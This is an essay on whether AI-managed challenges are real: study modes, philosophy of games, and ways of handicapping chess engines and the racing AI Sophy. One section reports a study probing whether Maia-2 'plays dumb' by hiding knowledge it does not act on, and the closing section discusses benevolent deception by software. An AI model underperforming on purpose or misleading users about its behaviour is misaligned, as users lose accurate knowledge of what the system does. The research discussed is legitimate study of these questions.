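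Some companies already let users choose to get less direct help from AI. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's Study Mode in July 2025 to take people through problems step by step instead of just giving the answer, and users can turn it on or off. Many players said they liked having this kind of choice, and the mode doesn't hide that the AI is limiting its help. But letting users choose also makes the mode hard to evaluate, because pupils who leave it on may be keener to learn than those who turn it off, so they would probably get better marks even if the mode did nothing.

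More people might stay in a guiding mode if it is the default than if they have to seek it out. When people with earned access unlocked the writing mode, the assistant remained in the guiding mode until they chose to switch. Of the 98 who unlocked the writing mode, only 46 sent it a prompt. But they had already begun their essays by the time they unlocked it, and they had signed up for a paid writing task. A pupil with homework due in ten minutes might switch immediately.

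To find out, researchers could make a study mode the default for a random half of a school's pupils and let all pupils change the setting or use other tools. After a term, everyone would predict their mark and then take an exam without AI. The researchers would then compare the two halves as originally assigned, including pupils who switched the mode off on the first day.

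## What makes a challenge real rather than fake?

A challenge can be real even if somebody created it on purpose. Hardly anyone thinks tennis is fake because somebody put a net across the court. The same reasoning applies to a pupil who leaves a study mode on and works through equations that another chatbot would solve for her in seconds, though she may feel that the difficulty is fake because it is deliberate.

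### Obstacles that nobody needs

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka explains the full definition in *Games and the Good* (2006), an exchange with John Tasioulas. A player pursues a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching it, so a golfer can't carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The player accepts these rules willingly because they make the game possible.

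The last condition rules out a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. His method is inefficient too, but he would switch to the machine if he could. Hurka writes in the New Statesman (2019) that a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride.

So an obstacle can be artificial without being fake. The pupil is more like the climber if she turned on the study mode because she wants to learn. If her school imposed it and she only wants to finish her homework, she is more like the farmer, even though the equations are just as hard.

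Making an obstacle easier doesn't make it fake either, though it may produce a different game. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), "Soulslikes", punishing action games in the style of *Dark Souls*, may need some minimum difficulty to remain Soulslikes. A player who beats an easier boss has still beaten a boss. If her win is fake, it must be because it doesn't amount to what it seems to, and philosophers disagree about what a win has to amount to.

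### A real chance to lose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, proposed one answer in his essay *High Challenge* (2008). He starts from the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. But games take effort too, so people would want programs that help them play. One programmer would then be making the game harder while another made it easier, and it would be simpler to make the game easy from the start. Eventually people would just stare at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

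He thinks real effort and real victory are missing at that point, along with someone to experience them. In a race, the other runners have to be real, and the runner needs a real chance of winning or losing. She also has to rely on her own running and willpower rather than press a button marked "Win".

Yudkowsky means that no outside process should have picked the winner, though the laws of physics may still determine the result. A race is still real if a gust of wind happens to help the runner, but not if an organizer switches on a giant fan to make sure she wins.

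This works well for fans and buttons. It is harder to apply to a program that only shifts the odds, because the program influences who wins without fully determining it.

### Doing something difficult

Another answer is that a win is worth having because it was hard to get. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that many great achievements produce nothing of value. The first ascent of Everest was a great achievement, even though being on top of Everest is worth nothing in itself. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, though not for most people, because he finds it very difficult.

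Difficulty alone doesn't make something an achievement, as *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) explains using a lottery. The winner bought a ticket, and winning was hard in the sense that it was extremely unlikely, but she didn't win through skill. Bradford therefore requires that the person competently cause the result.

Hurka adds a measure of achievement that he calls artificial but illustrative. Each goal a person reaches without relying on luck counts as one unit, plus one for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose that to beat a boss, a player must break its shield and destroy its cannon, and each of these takes two smaller skills, such as dodging a particular attack. The four skills count 1 each, the shield and the cannon 3 each, and the victory 7. The total is 17, compared with 7 for seven unconnected goals.

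If the player breaks the shield and destroys the cannon but then dies, she misses out on the 7 units for victory but keeps 10. The exact figures aren't important, but the model accounts for how much a player can achieve in a fight she loses, which a record of wins and losses leaves out.

### Is the feeling of struggle enough?

Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, is the usual test of whether it is enough for a struggle to feel real. The machine stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be climbing Everest, say, while she is actually sitting still, and she can't tell the difference. Theunissen explains that Nozick expects us to hesitate before plugging in, because we would be giving up our agency to consume a scripted show. If the feeling of struggle were enough, we would have no reason to hesitate.

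An ordinary video game isn't an experience machine. Although the monster a player fights doesn't exist, she really decides when to dodge, and the monster loses health because of what she does. The experience machine thought experiment counts against games only where they follow a script while letting the player believe she is deciding the result.

In *Games and the Art of Agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2019) comes close to the view that the struggle is enough. He distinguishes achievement play, which is playing to win, from striving play, in which people adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. He once took up racquetball with his wife. Suppose the two were evenly matched and a professional offered free lessons to him alone. He argues that he could sensibly refuse because the lessons would ruin their close games, whereas someone who cared only about winning would accept.

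A striving player may want what Nguyen calls harmony between self and challenge, when her abilities are only just enough for the task. This resembles the balance in flow theory, and Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, thinks it is too easy to achieve. A beginner at her limit on an easy climb has as much harmony as an expert at his limit on a hard one. The beginner could never have more of it than she has now, so it gives her no reason to improve. Hurka also uses the experience machine as an objection to Nguyen, since it could provide the sense of being stretched to the limit without any climbing.

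The complaint about beginners applies to DDA, because a game that always keeps its players at their limits puts beginners and experts in the position Hurka describes. If difficulty is relative to the person, as the shoelace example suggests, their wins might be equally great achievements. Hurka thinks the expert's win is the greater achievement, because what the expert does is harder by any standard.

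In *Defending Games*, Nguyen agrees that a struggling beginner may be having a more valuable experience than an expert who does the same thing automatically, even if spectators would rather watch the expert. But he denies that difficulty is what makes playing worthwhile. Guidebooks for bouldering, a kind of climbing without ropes, rate each route from V0 to V16 for difficulty and separately give it up to four stars for quality. Many visitors look for routes with high star ratings. Nguyen also borrows an example from Tasioulas: counting every blade of grass on a lawn would be very difficult but barely worth doing.

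Nguyen also values the experience of growing, from being hopeless at something to barely managing it and finally finding it easy. That gives the beginner a reason to improve after all, and a reason to object to a game that gets harder as fast as she improves, because she would never find it easy.

Nguyen's reply to Hurka doesn't discuss the experience machine, but it suggests an answer. He writes that a player's movements matter to her partly because she decided on them and they came from her own abilities. On the machine, nothing comes from her abilities. If Nguyen would reject the machine for that reason, then he too thinks the feeling of struggle isn't enough, and he and Hurka disagree about what makes a real struggle good. *Games and the Good Life* defends the view that games get their value from both play and achievement, so a player could lose some of one and keep the other.

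### Three bosses

Suppose a game has three versions of a boss. The first never changes, and practice raises a player's chance of beating it on each try from 20 to 60 percent. The second is the same boss with less health, and the game's menu states that anyone who has already lost ten times gets this version. Against this one, practice raises her chance from 50 to 70 percent. The third looks just like the first, but the game is programmed so that she loses the first four fights and wins the fifth, however well she plays.

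| | Fixed boss | Boss weakened by a known rule | Boss that loses on the fifth try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning before practice | 20% | 50% | 0% on the first four tries, 100% on the fifth |
| Chance of winning after practice | 60% | 70% | The same |
| Share of her later wins that she owes to practice | 67% | 29% | 0% |

The last row holds only if practice never makes her lose a fight she would otherwise have won. In a hundred fights against the fixed boss, she now wins 60. She would have won 20 of those without practice, so the other 40 are due to practice.

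The first two fights are real by Yudkowsky's test. The rule shifts the odds in the second, but the outcome isn't fixed and she can still lose. The third is fake because the game determines who wins and when.

Hurka and Bradford would presumably rank the fixed boss highest, because it is the hardest to beat. Beating the weakened boss is a smaller achievement, but still one. The help raises a practised player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and a beginner's by 30, so it matters less to the practised player. A player who beats the third boss wins by luck, as in a lottery, but doesn't know it. She may still have broken the shield and destroyed the cannon through her own skill, in which case she keeps 10 of the 17 units in Hurka's model.

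If only the feeling counts, all three are equally good as long as they feel equally hard. The third could even be the best, because four defeats followed by a win make a better story than winning on the second try. Her results wouldn't reveal the difference either. A beginner needs five tries on average to beat the fixed boss, so a win on the fifth would look ordinary.

Nguyen could say that the struggle against the third boss was partly real, since the player did all the dodging herself. But she would be wrong to feel that she was finally just good enough to win, or that she had grown into the fight.

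### Hidden help that leaves effort some influence

The third boss is an easy case for anyone who thinks reality matters at all. Hidden help that still leaves the player something to do is harder to judge. If the menu no longer included the explanation for the second boss, her chances would still be 50 percent before practice and 70 after. She would have to try just as hard, she could still lose, and practice would help her just as much.

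The change is in what she believes. According to Epoché Magazine's *How to drive a car*, Bradford holds that a person causes a result competently to the extent that she has justified, true beliefs about how her actions cause it. Most of this player's beliefs are true. She knows that dodging kept her alive and that her sword wore the boss down. She is wrong only about how much damage it took to beat the boss. This makes her slightly less competent, which makes her win slightly less of an achievement. Against the boss that loses on the fifth try, however, she is wrong about the main reason she won, because she thinks it was playing better.

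The error is larger for players who haven't practised. Against the original boss, a beginner would win 20 percent of the time instead of 50, while a practised player would win 60 percent of the time instead of 70.

Suits's definition also requires the player to accept the rules willingly, and she can't accept a rule she has never heard of. If she would have agreed to the weaker boss, keeping it secret may do her little harm. If she would have turned it down, as the climber turns down the helicopter, the game has replaced the contest she chose with another. Whether a designer may do that is a separate ethical question, but the change affects what she has achieved even if the designer had good reasons.

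Some programs let the player influence one outcome but not another. Suppose a game keeps the original boss but secretly adds 20 percentage points to the player's chance of winning after every loss. A beginner who starts at 20 percent is certain to win by her fifth try, and a practised player who starts at 60 percent is certain to win by her third. On average, the beginner needs about 2.5 tries and the practised player about 1.5. Practice helps a player win sooner, but she will eventually win without it unless she gives up.

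By Yudkowsky's test, a player who wins on the first try has really succeeded, because nobody chose that outcome. But the designer did choose that everyone who kept trying would win eventually, so finishing the game shows only persistence, though the number of tries it took still partly reflects her skill. If the adjustment instead cancels out her improvement, the outcome of each fight is open but her long-run share of wins is fixed.

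Asking which results depend on the player therefore seems better than calling a whole game real or fake. A challenge is real, for a particular goal, to the extent that the player's actions affect whether she reaches it and she isn't badly wrong about how much they matter. This definition is less tidy than any of the philosophers' answers, but it explains why the weakened boss seems fine when the menu mentions it and slightly suspect when it doesn't.

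Whether only feelings matter also affects how to understand the players who felt that their achievement had shrunk when they later learned that a game had adjusted its difficulty. If only feelings matter, the researchers caused the loss by telling them and could have prevented it by saying nothing. If more than feelings matter, and the game really had helped them, the players learned of a loss that had already happened.

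### When the result matters

The goals discussed so far, such as killing a boss, have been worthless in themselves. Yudkowsky deliberately considers a goal that matters. In his example, someone could spend twenty years working on a cure for cancer, gaining knowledge, skill and friends along the way, but an alien superintelligence offers her the cure for thirty dollars. He says she should take it at once, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she might have had in solving the problem.

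People want cancer gone and hardly care how it happens, but when they play a game, they want the process of reaching the goal. Yudkowsky thinks curing cancer is a fine thing to work on now but would make a poor long-run meaning of life, because someday somebody will cure it and the work will be over.

The researcher may still lose something by accepting the cure. Hurka thinks an activity is better in itself, not just more useful, if it succeeds in producing something good. That is why he admires a great reformer such as Nelson Mandela more than a champion golfer or chess player, even if their feats were equally difficult. By accepting the cure, she gives up the chance of that better kind of achievement. She should accept it anyway, because the patients have far more to lose.

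The same task can be a game for one person and serious for another. A driver who enjoys controlling a car can do so on a racetrack, where everyone has agreed to the risk. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, John Danaher (2019) argues that people clearly shouldn't insist on driving themselves if self-driving cars are safer, since the risk falls on others too. He also argues that if machines can relieve suffering better than people can, people may even have a duty to step aside.

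Learning doesn't fit either description neatly. A teacher already knows the answer to the equation she sets, so nobody needs the pupil's answer, but the pupil needs the skill, and at present she can get it only by practising. A tutor that holds back the answer therefore isn't giving her a fake task, provided the struggle teaches her something. If it doesn't, she is just doing sums by hand, like the farmer with his harvest.

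### Purpose once machines can do everything

This distinction matters more as machines take over more necessary tasks. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores the extreme case, in which AI can do everything better than people. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In the shallow kind, machines do all the paid work, and people need a culture that teaches them to enjoy leisure. In the deep kind, even private projects lose their practical point. Tiny robots could exercise a person's body while she sleeps, and AI could write new knowledge directly into her brain, which would remove the pupil's reason for practising equations.

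In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom uses golf to explain what he calls artificial purpose. Golfers set themselves an arbitrary goal that includes a limit on how they may reach it. People in utopia could likewise set themselves goals that include doing without the AI. This is Suits's definition again. Suits also imagined a utopia, where people could have houses just by wishing for them, but one inhabitant builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill.

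Danaher recommends much the same life. He worries that automation will cut the connection between what people do and the good results they care about, in science and charity as well as in dull jobs. The Dublin Review of Books reports that his book *Automation and Utopia*, also from 2019, argues at length for each of two responses. People could merge with technology to keep up with the machines, or they could leave the work to machines and look for meaning elsewhere. In the chapter he prefers the second, partly because a successful merger might return everyone to the working life he wants them to escape. He imagines people devoting themselves to families, friends and games, and he adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game serves no higher purpose.

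### Is it empty to make an effort that nobody needs?

Some people find this future bleak because they feel that doing something by hand is only pretending if a machine could do it instantly. Hammerton expects that some people would feel this way in Bostrom's utopia, however pleasant their lives were. He notes that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires producing something of value, which nobody in that utopia could do.

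People already take on challenges that machines could spare them. They still climb Everest, even though helicopters exist. Danaher makes a similar point about furniture makers, since machines can already make a table more efficiently. He also argues that success can be real without real stakes. The skills people develop in games are real, and so are the friendships and the frustration. On the theory he borrows from Alasdair MacIntyre, courage always belongs to a particular activity, such as war or football, so courage shown in a game is still real courage.

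These replies show that unnecessary effort can be real, but not that it can replace everything people get from being needed. Hurka, who thinks highly of games, concedes this. Someone in utopia could perform all of a doctor's procedures, but if pushing a button would cure the patient anyway, her work would lack the value of actually curing people. She couldn't restore that value by hiding the button, because then the patient would be suffering to give her a purpose.

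Bostrom argues that some purposes would survive because people want some things from particular people. Someone whose friend wants her to do something herself can't delegate it. His interviewer gives the example of a wedding speech, which might be excellent but still disappoint the couple if an AI gave it. Traditions can work the same way, because a crowd of robots performing a ritual wouldn't be continuing it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, finds some versions of this gimmicky, such as one person promising to be sad unless another climbs Everest, purely to give the climber a reason. That purpose does seem fake, but the couple's wish doesn't, probably because they would want their friend to give the speech even if she had plenty of other things to do.

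Alexander also wonders whether sport would survive if a computer could predict exactly how much anyone would lift after two years of perfect training. The contest would still be real by Yudkowsky's test, because the weightlifters would have to do the lifting and nobody would have chosen the winner. But Alexander doubts that it would be exciting. If he is right, a challenge can be real and still lose most of its appeal.

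Alexander's favorite idea in Bostrom's book is a zone where utopia doesn't apply and no machine will rescue anyone. Bostrom suggests such zones because a climber who knows that a machine will rescue her isn't facing the danger that earlier climbers faced, even if she never falls. Alexander asks what should happen when someone lying in a crevasse there changes her mind and shouts for help. If the machine comes, the danger was never quite real, and if it doesn't, she dies for a hobby. The pupil with her equations would risk only a bad evening if she made a similar commitment by telling her tutor not to give her the answer before tomorrow, even if she begs.

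## How can a much stronger AI give a person a real contest?

A pupil can keep a task challenging by refusing an AI's help, but someone who wants an AI as an opponent may find it far too strong for her. Chess players have faced this problem for about twenty years. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, say they can hardly measure its lead over people any more, because someone would first have to draw or win at least a handful of games against it. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that a grandmaster scored only 4 points out of 44 against Leela, another free engine, which has become much stronger since.

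Many people still want to play against programs, so developers have to make the programs beatable. Four tests help judge how well they do this: whether the person can win, whether playing better raises her chance of winning, whether the opponent tries, in the sense of playing the move it rates best, and whether she knows what holds it back. The first two matter because the result of a real challenge has to depend on her. The last two matter because they affect whether a win means what she thinks it means.

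### Engines that blunder at random

A simple way to weaken a chess engine is to make it play a bad move occasionally. According to *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), Stockfish at reduced strength compares several candidate moves after a shallow search, then applies a random bias that can favor a weaker one.

Players have long complained about chess engines that play well and then blunder on purpose. In ChessBase's *The last hurrah for intelligent mistakes* (2005), one reader wrote that when a computer plays well and then drops a piece for no reason, someone has obviously dumbed it down for one move, and "Nobody enjoys winning that way." Another complained of engines that give away a rook and then win a pawn with a four-move combination. In the forum thread *AI silliness*, a beginner describes a bot that seems to play occasional moves at a 300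 level and the rest of the same game at a 2000 level.

Suppose an engine plays perfectly except for a 3 percent chance on each move of giving away a piece. In about 30 percent of 40-move games it never gives one away, and practically nobody can beat it. In the other games, one extra piece may still not be enough, because an engine that plays perfectly a knight down beats most people. To lose to an average player, the engine has to give away pieces repeatedly. The player still needs the skill to notice and exploit each mistake, but she wins mainly because the program is designed to make them.

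Limiting how far the engine looks ahead is more honest, since it then plays the best move it can find. But unlike a person, it sees everything within its short horizon and nothing beyond it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that 15 depth-limited versions of Stockfish chose the move a person had played between 33 and 41 percent of the time. All of them matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best predictor of almost any group, including fairly weak players. The researchers' website, Maia Chess, describes the weakened versions as regular Stockfish "with a lot of noise mixed in".

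*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) found that shallow versions of Stockfish also kept more tension on the board than people of the same estimated strength, although estimates of an engine's strength are very uncertain at those depths.

### Maia, which predicts what people play

A ChessBase reader had suggested a better approach in 2005, which was to take games between players rated about 1500 and adjust a program until it chose the same moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did this on a much larger scale with Maia. They took the neural network design of AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, and trained it on human games from the website Lichess to predict the next human move, whether or not that move was good. They made nine models for ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games.

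Maia's best accuracy at predicting human moves was about 53 percent, and each Maia model did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did. Unlike most engines, it doesn't search through possible continuations. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

No model could get close to 100 percent accuracy, so 53 percent is better than it sounds. If 60 percent of players in some position choose one move and 40 percent choose another, even a perfect model is right only 60 percent of the time. This variation also explains how a model of weak players can be stronger than they are. If 60 percent of 1100-rated players see a threat and the rest overlook it, a program that always plays the most common move never overlooks it.

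*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the original nine models with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account, and Maia Chess (2025) made it the basis of a public training site in July 2025. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe its successor, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. They trained it on fast games from January 2023 to July 2025. On the same 884,049 positions, Maia-3 predicted 57.1 percent of moves, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 51.6 percent for the original models. Anyone can download it from CSSLab, the Toronto group behind Maia, and play against it. *Matilda* (2026), by another team, calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves and mentions a similar network for Go. But Monroe and colleagues tested only its predictions, not how it performs against people or whether people enjoy playing it.

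Models can also imitate a particular person. This used to take at least 5,000 of the person's games, but according to *Matilda*, a system called Maia4All can do it with about 20. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes how Maia4All builds on Maia-2. A player could perhaps compete against a model of herself from a year ago to see how much she has improved.

### Allie, which also thinks and resigns like people

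In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) went further in testing whether a human-like program can give people an even game. Their program, Allie, treats chess moves the way a language model treats words. They built it by training GPT-2, an early language model, on 91 million fast games that people played on Lichess in 2022.

The chess program Allie predicts a person's next move, how many seconds they would think about it, and who will win. It can also resign. In test games, it would have resigned in 86 percent of the positions where the human player did, and in only 0.1 percent of the positions where the human played on. To set its strength, it blends two learned codes, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, using half of each for a rating of 1750.

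Allie scored only 11 percent against people rated above 2400 when it relied on imitation alone, without search. The researchers therefore let it explore continuations in proportion to the time it predicted a person would spend on the move. If it predicts twice the average thinking time, it explores about 100 continuations instead of the usual 50. The search favors moves that are likely to win but penalizes those that stray too far from what people play. That may be why search didn't make Allie's predictions less accurate, as it had Maia's. Allie's accuracy was 55.9 percent with search and 55.7 percent without.

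Over several weeks, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against Maia and different versions of Allie. The researchers grouped the players by rating and measured the gap between each group's average rating and each program's playing strength against that group.

| Program | Average gap, in Elo points | Largest gap | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
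| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, equal search on every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search based on thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

A gap of 49 points means the stronger side should score about 57 percent, which is close to an even match. The comparison puts Maia at a disadvantage against the highest-rated players, because its strongest model imitates players rated 1900 and had to face people rated 2500. Against beginners, Allie without search came closest to an even match. Search helped Allie keep up with experts but made it slightly too strong for beginners.

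Allie's mistakes didn't always seem human either. One player rated 2038 said that a piece Allie lost "seemed to come out of nowhere", and others complained about blunders late in the game. All the players knew they were facing a program, which may have made them look for machine-like mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a test in which players don't know whether the opponent is human.

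*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) included a similar test, but only to select participants. Fourteen people watched 20 recorded excerpts from chess games and said which side, if any, was a bot. The twelve who passed had a median score of 75 percent. But the test offered "neither" as an answer only for games between two humans, so someone who chose it whenever it appeared and guessed the rest would also average 75 percent. The result therefore doesn't establish that the participants could recognize bots by their play.

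### Is a program that imitates a weak player trying?

A real beginner who misses a threat has usually failed to see it. A human-like program might detect the threat but play as if it hadn't. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested Maia-2 for this in *Playing Dumb*. They collected over a million positions in which it blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the network's internal activity whether each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, was present on the board.

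The classifiers were correct about 96 percent of the time, and this hardly changed with the rating setting, so the information was still there when Maia-2 played like a novice. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest setting, this raised the share of new positions in which the program chose the best move from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

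That doesn't show that Maia-2 is a strong player playing below its ability, because a network can represent a threat without computing the right response, and the retraining supplied the right responses. A retrained layer also lost much of its advantage on concepts left out of its retraining. Maia-2's design has no step that selects the best move and then rejects it, which a randomly weakened engine may have.

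Maia's developers trained it only to predict human moves, so it doesn't really try to win or lose. It imitates people who were trying to win, and for many players that may be close enough to a real contest. Allie with search comes closer, since it looks for winning moves with roughly as much effort as a person would spend.

### Leela at full strength with fewer pieces

Leela's developers remove some of its pieces without reducing its strength, which chess players call giving odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) explains how to challenge the first Leela program to play this way. The player sets up a board on which Leela has only one knight, so she knows exactly what the handicap is.

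An ordinary engine is poor at this kind of chess because it assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly. A knight down against a perfect opponent, it would lose whatever it played, so it has little basis for choosing a difficult position over a simple one. The developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes Leela allow for a weaker opponent. Sadler, a grandmaster who has studied its games, explains that creating tension then matters more than playing the objectively best moves. Leela may even sacrifice another pawn or two to get winning chances. Unlike deliberate blunders, these sacrifices are meant to beat the person.

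Contempt worked less well with fewer pieces on the board, so the developers trained a special network. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how it learned from games in which Leela started without a knight against another engine that imitated strong human players. Human-like play therefore also helped produce the full-strength opponent.

The new network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player and 10 extra seconds per move. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only 3 of 21 such games against grandmasters and lost 10. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) added the results of a contest in which Leela started without its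 queen and the human without a knight. A titled player could win $300 by beating Leela over 30 consecutive games.

| Opponent | What Leela gave up | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes each, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet, usually about a minute each | Even |
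| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes each, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
| Felix Xie | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes each, plus 1 second a move | 32–25 |

Xiong, a grandmaster, was the only player to win the prize. He had a losing record on his first day and said that many earlier games against Leela without its queen had helped him. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move made a large difference. Leela's advantage would shrink in slower games. In the next contest, which began on March 21, Leela started without either knight, and each player had three minutes with no extra time per move.

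Weaker players need larger handicaps. Since December 2024, people have been able to choose from 21, ranging from a missing knight to a missing queen and both rooks. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that each point of material is worth about 70 Elo points, with a knight counting as 3 points, a rook as 4.6 and a queen as 9. Playing white is worth another 100 Elo points. Suppose a player used to break even when Leela lacked a rook and a knight, and now breaks even when it lacks two knights. By this estimate, she has improved by 1.6 × 70, or about 112 Elo points. She can see her progress in the smaller handicap, as a Go player can when she needs fewer handicap stones.

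The rule is only approximate. It puts the difference between a missing queen and a queen for a knight at 210 Elo points, but the developers' earlier programs for those two handicaps were more than 400 points apart.

### How the methods compare

| | Engine that blunders at random | Program that plays like people | Full strength with fewer pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person win? | Yes, if it blunders often enough | Yes | Yes, with a large enough handicap |
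| Does playing better help? | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Does the opponent try? | No | It plays moves people make when trying | Yes |
| Does the person know the terms? | Only roughly | Yes, if the description is truthful | Yes, she can see them |

Leela clearly passes the tests on trying and on terms. Whether the person can win depends on how well she chooses the handicap. In the forum thread *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, a contributor recommends one that is a bit difficult but doesn't make the results too one-sided. A beginner who starts against Leela missing one knight will lose every game, even after getting a little better.

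Human-like programs can pass all four tests, but a rating alone doesn't always describe them truthfully. Against 1100-rated players, Maia performed like someone rated 1251. If the site called it an 1100-rated opponent, those players would expect to score 50 percent but would score about 30. It would be better for the site to say that the program chooses moves typical of people with a certain rating, and to give its measured strength against real opponents. The site shouldn't claim that the program is doing its best.

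The description should also mention whether the program adapts. Against a fixed opponent rated 1500, a player who improves from 1400 to 1600 can expect her score to rise from 36 to 64 percent. If Allie's strength rises with the player's rating, only that rating will show her progress, as with matchmaking.

An engine with a limited search could also pass all four tests if it displayed how far ahead it looks. Complaints about its style show that a fair opponent may still be unpleasant to play against.

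### Which opponents do people enjoy?

Most of these results concern strength or move prediction, but Zhang and colleagues also asked players about the experience after their games. Of those who answered, 28.9 percent strongly agreed that Allie was human-like, compared with 24.8 percent for Maia. For enjoyment, the figures were 38.6 percent for Allie and 27.5 percent for Maia. People who liked the program may have been more willing to answer, and the study had no randomly weakened engine for comparison. Some players wrote that Allie was better than low-level Stockfish, with its absurd mistakes, but these comments can't show how large the difference is.

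Nobody seems to have done a comparable survey for Leela's odds games. By December 2024, people had spent a total of 100 days playing Leela without its queen and 60 days playing it without a knight, so some clearly like it. But these players had sought out an unusual challenge, and most casual players might not want to lose to an opponent with no queen.

Knowing that the opponent is a program can make a game less enjoyable. Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, combined nine studies of enjoyment, motivation and emotional reactions and found an advantage for human opponents of 0.63 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.32 to 0.94. In many of these studies, a computer also controlled the supposedly human opponent, so the difference came from what people believed about their opponent. More than half of the measurements came from two studies by one research group, which showed some of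 the largest effects. In three of the four experiments that tested whether people chose to play again, the kind of opponent made little difference.

Ito notes that the opponent's strength may change this effect, a possibility the studies hadn't explored. Someone who wants to beat an engine that can beat grandmasters may prefer that opponent because it isn't human.

### Racing against Gran Turismo Sophy

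Sophy, an AI driver for the racing game *Gran Turismo*, learned to drive largely by practising and became better than the best human players. Drivers have to react continuously, so they can't study the position before each move as chess players can. But racing games offer many ways to handicap a superhuman opponent, such as giving it a slower car or a later start.

Sony first let the public race against Sophy for about a month in early 2023 to learn from players' experience, according to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023). The full release, Sophy 2.0, was for players of all abilities and could drive more than 340 cars, up from 4, on nine tracks. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and let people use Sophy in races they set up themselves. In the announcement of that version, Sony AI's deputy president Pete Wurman spoke of an agent that "inspires them to improve their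 racing skills" (Sony AI, 2025). A study of players' lap times could test whether players do improve.

Sophy 3.0 came out on December 4, 2025 with 50 new races (PlayStation Blog, *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC coming December 4*, 2025). Only buyers of a paid add-on could race against it (Motor1, *Gran Turismo 7 Is Getting One of Its Biggest Updates Ever*, 2025). The studio was still updating the add-on in April 2026 (PlayStation Blog, *Gran Turismo 7 update 1.69 available today*, 2026).

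The developers changed the balance of the new races soon after their release. In a comment on GTPlanet's *Surprise Gran Turismo 7 Update Brings Bugfixes and Power Pack Rebalancing*, a player who always chose the hardest setting said that Sophy had been a real test before the update. Afterwards, the player was four seconds a lap faster and found the races too easy. This is one person's report, but it shows that a player of a racing game can measure a change in the opponent to a fraction of a second.

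She couldn't tell from the lap times alone why Sophy was slower. Sophy passes the test of trying if it drives a less powerful car as fast as it can, just as Leela passes when it plays without a knight, but it fails if it has an equal car and brakes early to let her past, even if the finish is close. A game could make the difference clear by listing both cars' power and weight before the race and promising that Sophy will drive its own car as fast as it can.

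## May an AI hide that it is managing the difficulty?

A racing game that lists both cars' power and weight shows the player how her opponent is handicapped. Some designers would rather hide this from her, sometimes for her own sake. If she races better when she believes the cars are equal, the list may do her more harm than good.

### Deception meant to help

Engineers have long misled people for their own convenience. In the 1960s, the hardware in early electronic telephone networks sometimes dialled the wrong number. According to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, engineers let these calls go through instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, so they hung up and tried again. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) defined benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the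 user as well as the developer. They argued that researchers had concentrated on getting rid of malicious deception and neglected cases where deception helps.

The telephone example shows how much that definition can allow. Callers avoided an annoying message, but they blamed themselves for the company's mistake, and the company kept its reputation for reliability.

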